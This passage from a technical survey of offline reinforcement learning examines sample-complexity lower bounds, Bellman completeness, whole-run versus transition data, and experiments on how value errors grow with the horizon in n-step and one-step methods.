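Jia and colleagues answer both points for evaluating a given policy, and their result shows why the tournament needed stronger coverage. When there are so many states that none is likely to appear in the data twice, and every candidate function gives the same values to a group of states, the learner cannot tell those states apart and can do no better than treat them as one. The group's transitions are then an average of its members' transitions, weighted by how often each member appears in the data.

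Applying the definition of concentrability to this grouped process gives a new coefficient, C̄, which ignores groups that the policy visits with probability below ε. Jia and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy to within ε takes at least on the order of C̄/ε samples in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. An adapted tournament succeeds with on the order of C̄ · H⁶ · ln(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples.

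The coefficient C̄ can be far larger than C, as an example with three states per step, x₁, x₂ and x₃, shows. The class cannot distinguish x₁ from x₂. A run starts in x₁ with probability (H−1)/(2H), in x₂ with probability 1/(2H), and otherwise in x₃, which it never leaves. There are two actions:

- "Advance" moves x₁ to x₂ and x₂ to x₃.
- "Wait" keeps x₁ in x₁ and x₂ in x₂ with probability 1/2, and otherwise leads to x₃.

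The policy under evaluation always advances, so it is in x₃ from step 3 onwards. The policy that collects the data advances with probability 1/H² and otherwise waits.

At H = 20, x₁ makes up 95 per cent of the data for the group {x₁, x₂} at step 1 and 87.5 per cent at step 19, because waiting reduces the data from both states at the same rate. Advancing from x₁ leads to x₂, so in the grouped process the policy that always advances stays in the group with probability 0.95 at step 1 and 0.875 at step 19. It is still in the group at step 20 with probability 0.086, although in the true process that probability is zero. The data policy's probability of being in the group halves at nearly every step, so only about one record in a million at step 20 comes from the group, and only one in 400 of those shows the action "advance".

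| Horizon H | Ordinary C | Coefficient C̄ of the grouped process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 13,900 | 34 million |
| 40 | 119,000 | 130 trillion |

The ordinary coefficient grows like H³, and C̄ grows exponentially in H. To turn this into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues replace each of the three states with a large set of observable states and add three more kinds of state per step. The function class contains two functions, and every method needs 2^Ω(H) samples. Here the growth comes from the horizon itself, as in FVI's failures, and the data at every step come from a single policy's visits.

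### Why whole runs do not help here

A learner given whole runs could solve this version of the problem by finding those in which the data policy happened to advance twice in a row and seeing where they ended up. At H = 20, the policy does this at a given pair of steps once in 160,000 runs, which is rare but not exponentially rare in the horizon.

Jia and colleagues block this by replacing each step except the last with K copies of itself. In the first K − 1 copies, "advance" leaves the state as it is, and "wait" draws a new state at random from the data distribution for that step. The data policy picks each action with equal probability in each of these copies. A run keeps its original state only if the policy picks "advance" every time, which has a probability of about one in a million for K = 21. In nearly all runs, the states before and after the copies are unrelated, so a whole run gives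 no more information than separate transitions. The policy under evaluation always advances, so the copies don't change its state or its value, and they at most double the coefficient C.

The resulting theorem again gives a lower bound of 2^Ω(H) runs, now for an accuracy of order 1/H. The copies lengthen a run from H to (H−1)K + 1 steps, so the bound grows more slowly as a function of the new length, but still faster than any polynomial.

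### Whole runs when every policy has linear values

These hard problems require only that the function class contain the values of the policy being evaluated. Tkachuk and Weisz show that data from whole runs does help when the values of all policies are linear in known features. This assumption does not imply Bellman completeness. Suppose that in some state the action "up" gives reward 1 and leads to a state worth 0, while "down" gives reward 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.5. Both actions are worth 1 under every policy, so they may share a feature vector. But if the learner overestimates the value of the state after "down" as 0.6, the backup gives 1 for "up" and 1.1 for "down". A linear function must assign both actions the same value when they share a feature vector, so it cannot represent this backup.

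The trouble arises only in states where the choice of action hardly matters, and there the learner can skip the choice. It follows the recorded run through such a state, adds up the rewards, and starts using its estimates again at the next state where the decision counts. Skipping can also be partial. If the rule skips the state at step 2 for certain, the one at step 3 with weight 0.7 and the one at step 4 not at all, the target for step 1 is

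0.3 · (r₁ + r₂ + f₃) + 0.7 · (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + f₄)

where f₃ and f₄ are the estimated values of the states at steps 3 and 4. With the right skipping rule, the backup of any function becomes linear, which is even stronger than completeness. If the rule skips only states where the choice of action changes the value by less than some threshold, the modification costs at most H times that threshold.

These targets need consecutive steps of the same run, which separate transitions do not provide. In the planted-state problem, every intermediate state has two identical actions, so the learner skips those states and the target for the risky action becomes the complete return. The function class is linear with two features and contains the values of every policy. Having whole runs instead of separate transitions is therefore enough to reduce the required sample size from unbounded to about 30 runs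 with each first action.

The learner is not given the rule for which states to skip, but on the order of Hd² numbers describe it, where d is the number of features. Tkachuk and Weisz consider all plausible rules and keep the one with the highest estimated value at the start. This is safe because each estimate is close to the value of a policy that the learner could follow, so none can exceed the optimal value by much.

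Their bound on the number of runs was of order C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε². *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) improves it to C³H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The improved bound is still very loose for the planted-state problem, where it gives about 290 million runs with evenly chosen actions and ε = 1/16. The improved bound also grows by a factor of 128 when the horizon doubles.

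Evaluating a given policy is harder with this approach, because the correct estimate need not be the highest one. Tkachuk and colleagues solve this case with on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² runs, if the learner knows the policy that collected the data. Neither paper gives an efficient way to search the skipping rules.

### Classes that are only partly incomplete

Separate transitions can also be enough if the class is not too far from complete. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studies the evaluation of a fixed policy in discounted problems. For each candidate f, he compares the distance from f's backup to the nearest candidate with the distance from f to its backup. Let β be the largest ratio of the first distance to the second. It is 0 for a complete class and cannot exceed 1, because f is itself a candidate.

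The method is Chen and Jiang's algorithm with the same class in both roles. It can measure only the difference between the two squared distances, which is at least 1 − β² times the squared distance from f to its backup. For a false candidate, incompleteness therefore shrinks the measured difference by a factor of at most 1/(1 − β²). This only multiplies the number of samples needed, so the error still goes to zero as the data grow, whereas the older bounds include a fixed term from the inherent Bellman error. The result also applies to FQE whenever its iterations converge.

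To compute this factor for the chains in the earlier examples, we count each step's states as separate states and use data that cover all steps equally.

| Problem | 1/(1 − β²) |
|---|---|
| Two chains, H = 4 | 22 |
| Two chains, H = 10 | 87,000 |
| Two chains, H = 20 | 92 billion |
| Two chains, overstatement growing by 3 per step instead of 2 | at most 4 at any horizon |
| Weights w and 2w, equal data, γ = 0.9 | 21 |
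| Planted states | infinite |

On the two chains, the factor quadruples with each step, as does the lower bound of Dann and colleagues. It stays small when the overstatement triples, which is the case where FVI succeeds with an incomplete class. For the weights w and 2w, the method incurs a factor of 21, while FVI diverges. On the planted states, the false candidate is closer to its own backup than any other candidate is to its own, so the data contain no evidence against it.

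Jia and colleagues summarise Zanette's result as a polynomial guarantee for any β below 1. The two chains show that the guarantee also requires β to stay at least a fixed distance below 1 as the horizon grows.

### Completeness with data on the best policy only

The lower bounds of Foster, Jia and their colleagues involve incomplete classes. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove one for a complete class of four functions, with data that cover the optimal policy well but not the others. Every method needs on the order of

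(1/ε) · min( √S, 1/Δ² )

transitions, where Δ is the margin by which the best action beats the others. With S equal to a trillion and Δ = 0.001, the minimum is a million.

The first decision is between two actions whose immediate rewards differ by Δ. The better one leads, through a large group of states, to a place where the action in the data is the right one. The other leads, through a different group, to a place where the right action is one of two that the data never contain. All the states in both groups have the same value, so the learner cannot use the function class to tell the groups apart. It must either detect the reward difference Δ or see the same state twice. If the data consist of whole runs, the minimum in the bound gains a third term, 2^H, and the bound shrinks by a factor polynomial in H.

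Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating the optimal values accurately is not enough to choose a good policy. When the best action's value exceeds the others' by a fixed margin and the function class is complete, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

### The assumption that separates the results

The table lists the results by what the data look like, which policies they cover, and what the class must contain.

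| Data | Policies covered | Function class | Samples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | All | Optimal values, complete | Polynomial | Chen and Jiang |
| Transitions | All, and every possible transition | Optimal values | Polynomial | Xie and Jiang |
| Transitions | Evaluated policy | Its values, β well below 1 | Polynomial | Zanette |
| Transitions | All | Values of every policy, linear | Grows with the number of states | Foster and colleagues |
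| Whole runs | All | Values of the evaluated policy | Exponential in H | Jia and colleagues |
| Whole runs | All | Values of every policy, linear | Polynomial | Tkachuk and Weisz; Tkachuk and colleagues |
| Transitions | Optimal policy | Optimal values, complete | Grows with √S or 1/Δ² | Liu and colleagues |

Realizability and a small C are therefore not enough on their own. If the data consist of separate transitions, adding completeness, a β well below 1, or coverage of every possible transition is enough. Linear values for every policy are enough if the data consist of whole runs, but not if they consist of separate transitions. Whole runs are not enough if the class is guaranteed to contain only the evaluated policy's values.

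It is less clear whether a good policy can be found from whole runs that cover all policies when the function class is only assumed to contain the optimal values. Tkachuk and colleagues list this as impossible, citing Liu and colleagues. But the class in that lower bound is Bellman complete, so FQI would succeed if the data covered every policy. The bound therefore depends on partial coverage and does not by itself settle this case.

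## Measured error growth in neural networks

The lower bounds so far concern problems that theorists designed to be hard, and most of the worked examples assume exact regressions. A deep Q-network instead takes millions of small gradient steps towards moving targets, and we usually can't check whether its function class is complete. We therefore need experiments to find out whether its errors also build up over a long horizon. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments, with datasets of up to a billion transitions.

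### A thousand times more data

Park and colleagues used four simulated robot tasks from a benchmark called OGBench. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a large maze. In the others, a robot arm solves a puzzle with 20 buttons, solves one with 24 buttons, or moves eight cubes into position. The learner gets a reward only for reaching a goal. Its data come from scripted policies that wander, press buttons or move cubes at random, without knowing the test goals. The datasets contain 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion transitions; 1 million is the usual size. To remove other difficulties, they gave the learner short lists of numbers instead of camera images and dropped some test goals that might require going beyond the data.

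One of the methods they tested, SAC+BC, trains a Q-network on one-step bootstrapped targets, and trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values while staying close to the recorded actions. They also ran it with targets that add up m recorded rewards before bootstrapping (usually called n-step targets). The table gives success rates in per cent after 5 million gradient steps.

| Task | One-step, 1M | One-step, 10M | One-step, 100M | m-step, 1M | m-step, 10M | m-step, 100M |
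|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze (m = 50) | 3 | 25 | 36 | 1 | 82 | 91 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons (m = 25) | 17 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 40 | 71 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons (m = 25) | 9 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| Eight cubes (m = 50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a billion transitions, the one-step method solved 16 per cent of attempts on each puzzle, while the m-step method solved 71 and 36 per cent. On the 20-button puzzle with 10 million transitions, the one-step method reached one of the five test goals 97 per cent of the time and never reached the other four. The same methods generally improved with more data from the same scripts on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so poor data do not explain these failures.

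An exponential sample requirement would produce such a plateau. If the requirement quadrupled with each extra step, as on the two chains, a thousand times more data would allow only about five more steps. But an error that does not depend on the amount of data, such as one caused by an incomplete function class or imperfect training, would also produce a plateau.

### A lock with up to 4,096 steps

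Park and colleagues built a task with known values, called combination-lock, to measure value errors directly. It has H states in a fixed random order and two actions. In each state, the correct action moves the agent one state forward and the other sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the final state. The network sees each state as a string of binary digits (12 for H = 4,096). Because the order is random, the string contains no information about the state's position.

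The experiment compared a one-step and a 64-step DQN at horizons from 256 to 4,096, without discounting. Each network was trained on data that covered its own targets evenly. The one-step network's data were state-action pairs drawn uniformly from all 2H possibilities. The 64-step network's data were random states, each followed by either 64 correct or 64 incorrect actions. At H = 4,096, the one-step network trained for 5 million gradient steps on batches of 512, so each of the 8,192 pairs appeared about 312,500 times. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, so there is no sampling noise and nothing to explore. A table would give exact values, so any remaining error comes from the fitting.

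The one-step method's success rate fell faster than the other method's as the horizon grew. Both methods had similar training losses, meaning they missed their own targets by similar amounts, but the one-step method made much larger errors in its value estimates. These errors grew with distance from the end of the run.

Errors can produce this result by adding up, without multiplying. Suppose every fit misses its target by the same amount in the same direction. The telescoping sum behind the older guarantees then gives an error at the first state of about 4,095 times that amount with one-step targets and 64 times with 64-step targets.

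Part of the difference in success rates may come from the 64-step method's wider margin between the values of correct and wrong actions. At the first of 4,096 states, the correct action is worth −4,095 and the wrong one −4,096, so errors of about 1 can reverse the choice. In the data for the 64-step method, an incorrect segment contains 64 wrong actions in a row, so its target is −64 − 4,095 = −4,159, and the margin is 64 instead of 1. Park and colleagues treat the optimal Q-functions of the two methods as identical, but by this calculation only the values of the correct actions agree. The value errors are a fairer comparison because Park and colleagues measure them against the number of steps remaining, which is the same for both methods.

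Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower updates of the target network brought the one-step method little or no improvement, either in success or in value errors. On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues tried nine kinds of change with the billion-transition datasets:

- networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than before, which took 8 days to train
- Transformers, more expressive policies, and ten Q-networks instead of two
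- weight decay, smaller learning rates and slower target updates
- larger batches and five times as many gradient steps

Weight decay, larger batches and longer training helped in the humanoid maze, but none helped much on the other tasks. Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed. They claim that one-step learning scales poorly with the horizon, meaning that it may require an impractical amount of computation and tuning.

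### What longer targets gain and cost

With m-step targets, the regression at step h fits

rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + rₕ₊ₘ₋₁ + f(sₕ₊ₘ)

where f is the current estimate. An estimate of the last step now needs about H/m backups to reach the first, so with m = 64 a horizon of 4,096 takes 64 backups.

How much this helps depends on how errors combine. If they add, the gain is at most a factor of m. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) derives this factor for targets in which the learner commits to m actions at once, where the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γᵐ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999 and m = 50, this term drops from 1,000 to about 20, almost the full factor of 50. If each backup multiplies the error, the gain can be far larger. A factor of 1.01 per backup compounds to about 5 × 10¹⁷ over 4,096 backups but to about 1.9 over 64.

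Multi-step targets add variance and bias. The sum of m independent noisy rewards has m times the variance of one reward. The bias arises because the recorded actions come from the data policy, so the target describes what happens if the learner takes the first action and then follows that policy for m − 1 steps. If the data policy takes the best action nine times out of ten, only 0.5 per cent of 50-step segments contain no mistake. On the combination lock, this bias happened to help, because it lowered the value of the wrong action from −4,096 to −4,159.

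A learner can correct the bias by reweighting segments, as importance sampling does with whole runs. Under Jiang and Xie's bound for importance sampling, the number of samples then grows with C_A to the power m. If the data come from choosing between two actions by coin flip, this factor is 32 at m = 5 and about 10¹⁵ at m = 50. The correction needs few samples only if the two policies nearly agree. Park and colleagues leave the bias uncorrected and acknowledge that their methods implicitly assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments. With only a million transitions, m-step targets did worse than one-step targets on both puzzles.

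Park and colleagues conclude that, besides the errors in the values, a longer horizon makes the mapping from a state and a distant goal to an action harder to learn. On the eight-cube task, SAC+BC failed with either kind of target at every dataset size. Imitation learning, which does not learn values, stayed at zero with an ordinary policy. It reached 26 per cent with 100 million transitions when it used a two-level policy, which first proposes an intermediate state 50 steps ahead and then the actions to get there.

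Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. A high-level policy proposes 32 intermediate states, a value function trained on m-step targets picks the best, and a low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that lead there. It reached 96 per cent on the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions. On the eight cubes, it fell from 36 per cent with 100 million transitions to 21 per cent with a billion, so more data did not always help this method either.

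### An earlier test with pre-trained features

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the exponential lower bound for linear features describes ordinary tasks. They used six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a simulated body walk. They trained an agent online with a deep learning method and took its final policy as the target policy. They used the last hidden layer of its value network as the feature vector. These features should represent the target policy's values almost exactly, because the network learned them for that purpose.

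The basic dataset contained a million samples from the target policy. Wang and colleagues added to it either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour, or a million from one of four weaker policies. They estimated the target policy's value with linear regressions on bootstrapped targets. They call this method FQI, but the earlier sections call it FQE because the policy is fixed. They chose the regularisation setting that gave the smallest true error, which a practitioner could not do.

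At least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, so C was at most about 3. A complete class would have had a polynomial guarantee under these conditions, but here adding data generally made the estimates worse. With samples from the weaker policies, the root mean squared error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy. One of the 9 was on the pole-balancing task, where the average value was about 90. Ranking the target policy against the weaker one requires an error smaller than the gap between their values, and the error was that small in only 5 of the 24 combinations.

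The experiment also included LSTD, and the table shows how its errors changed with the amount of random data.

| Task | Average value | Target policy's data only | + 0.5M random | + 1M random | + 2M random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

These errors are 5 to 8 times larger with the largest amount of random data than with none, but they do not explode. The errors above 1,000 came from the iterative method, in which each round multiplies the error in the weights by the matrix M from Perdomo and colleagues' condition. In some tasks, Wang and colleagues observed that the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

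A small simulation with 100 features, γ = 0.99 and 100 or 200 records confirmed the mechanism. Each record paired a random feature vector with an unrelated random vector for the next state, and the rewards were chosen so that linear values were exact. With no noise, the only error was in the starting weights. Over 100 rounds that error grew exponentially in both cases, though more slowly with 200 records, and closely followed the growth of the matrix powers.

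The tests do not measure how often such mixtures occur in real logs, and the target policy supplied an unusually large share of the data, which Wang and colleagues regard as a favourable case. They suspect that benchmarks built from a single agent's training history hide the problem, because most of the data in them resemble the policy under evaluation.

### What later work found

Several later studies also found that one-step targets do poorly on long tasks. *Transitive RL* (2025) reports that m-step targets and complete returns can do better, but that the best m differs from task to task. Its method combines the values of shorter stretches of a recorded run and matches the best m-step baseline without having to choose m. In the experiments of *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), methods with multi-step returns also beat one-step methods on standard tasks.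 On long tasks, though, taking long returns from the dataset appeared to increase the mismatch between the data and the learned policy. A method that used a model to directly predict the state several steps ahead had an average success rate about 69 per cent higher than one that used recorded returns.

Other work stresses the drawbacks of shortening the horizon. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives an example in which fixed three-step targets make the agent miss the best behaviour, because the recorded segments hide a good short-range decision. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard the information needed to identify the best policy, and that more data from the same process could not restore it.

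One way to use long runs without this bias is to treat them as constraints on the value estimates. The best policy does at least as well on average as following the recorded actions for some steps and acting optimally afterwards. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the ordinary one-step regression and adds a penalty for value estimates that violate such inequalities. The method improved on both one-step and m-step targets across robot locomotion and manipulation tasks. When transitions are random, penalising single samples introduces another bias, but the paper gives a bound on it that does not depend on the horizon.

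*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shortens the chain of backups much more. The method splits a recorded run at its midpoint, then splits each half, and so on down to single steps. The network learns the value of short stretches before the longer ones that depend on them. A run of 4,000 steps then takes about 12 levels, compared with 80 backups at m = 50. In a controlled experiment, value errors grew much more slowly than with standard backups. On the five hardest OGBench tasks, the method's average score was 64, compared with 55 for the best earlier method.

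In this scheme, errors do not shrink in proportion to the number of levels, because the distance from a state to a goal is the sum of the distances for the two halves, and their errors add too. If every fit adds an error of the same size and sign, a stretch of 4,096 steps accumulates 4,095 such errors, as many as with one-step backups. The shallow tree has a clear advantage if each fit also multiplies inherited errors, since a factor of 1.01 compounds to only 1.13 over 12 levels. Jeon and Lee also credit the order of training and the fact that the method does not select the largest of several noisy estimates.

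*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that the policy network itself becomes less sensitive to the goal as the horizon grows, so a weak result on a long task need not come from errors in the values. This effect adds to the difficulty that Park and colleagues saw with the eight cubes.

### Why bootstrapping often works

Bootstrapped methods such as DQN still solve many benchmark tasks. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw et al. (2023) suggest that this is because good decisions in many of these tasks do not depend on a long chain of accurate backups.

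They start from the Q-function of a policy that chooses every action at random. Complete returns are enough to estimate it, with no bootstrapping. If choosing the action with the largest of these values is already optimal, they call the problem 1-QVI-solvable. If the learner must first apply k − 1 exact Bellman backups, it is k-QVI-solvable. The effective horizon also takes account of how precisely the learner must know the values:

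effective horizon = the smallest value over k of k + log_A(1/Δₖ²)

Here A is the number of actions and Δₖ is the smallest margin between the best and next-best action in the values after those backups, when total rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 4 actions, k = 2 and a margin of 0.1, the effective horizon is about 5.3. For deterministic problems with a horizon of 100, the bound is then about 32 million steps of experience, before constants and logarithms, compared with 4¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences.

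Laidlaw and colleagues added randomness to 155 environments by repeating the previous action with probability 25 per cent. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. In many others, a few backups were enough to reach that level.

The SQIRL algorithm uses this idea to learn a policy. At each step it collects runs that follow the policy learned so far and then act at random. It fits a Q-function to the complete returns from k − 1 steps ahead, then applies k − 1 rounds of FQI to work back to the current step. If every round doubled the error, the four rounds at k = 5 would multiply it by 16, whatever the length of the run. SQIRL did as well as DQN and PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy directly, in 85 per cent of the environments where both found an optimal policy. It did not succeed in any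 environment where both failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare final performance, and DQN bootstraps through every step, so their results do not show that DQN's value errors stay small. The results suggest that on many benchmarks the learner can rank actions correctly even when its long-range values are poor. A short effective horizon cannot be the whole explanation, because DQN or PPO succeeded in some environments where SQIRL did not.

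The combination lock is at the other extreme. A random policy opens it only by guessing every action in a row correctly, so its values for the correct and the wrong action differ by an exponentially small share of the total. The effective horizon is then of the same order as H, so success on benchmarks is compatible with failure on the lock.

### Exponential growth or steady addition

Most of the evidence on robot tasks consists of success rates, which do not show whether errors add or multiply from step to step. Telling the two apart requires measuring value errors at several horizons. Doubling the horizon doubles the total error if each step adds the same amount, but squares the overall growth factor if each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor.

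Wang and colleagues' curves allow this test because each round of their method extends the planning horizon by one step. Error grows exponentially in their simulation and in some of their benchmark runs. The LSTD errors in the table are large, but they come from a single solution, so they don't measure growth per step.

The test is also possible in principle on the lock, since Park and colleagues vary the horizon by a factor of 16. They show that the errors grow with the distance from the end but do not estimate a rate. Over such long runs, a very small multiplier is hard to distinguish from additive growth. Multiplying an initial error of 1 by 1.002 at every step gives about 3,600 after 4,096 steps, while adding an error of 1 at every step gives 4,096. The value of the first state also falls from −255 on the shortest lock to −4,095 on the longest, so a sixteenfold increase in the error leaves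 the relative error almost unchanged.

None of these experiments measures how many samples are needed for a fixed accuracy as the horizon alone increases, which is the quantity in the lower bounds. Park and colleagues vary the amount of data on tasks of fixed length, Wang and colleagues vary the mixture and the number of rounds, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare environments that differ in more than their length. The lock could not provide this measurement as it stands, because it has no noise for extra samples to average out. Adding a noisy reward at the end while keeping the transitions fixed would let one count how many samples a network needs at each horizon.
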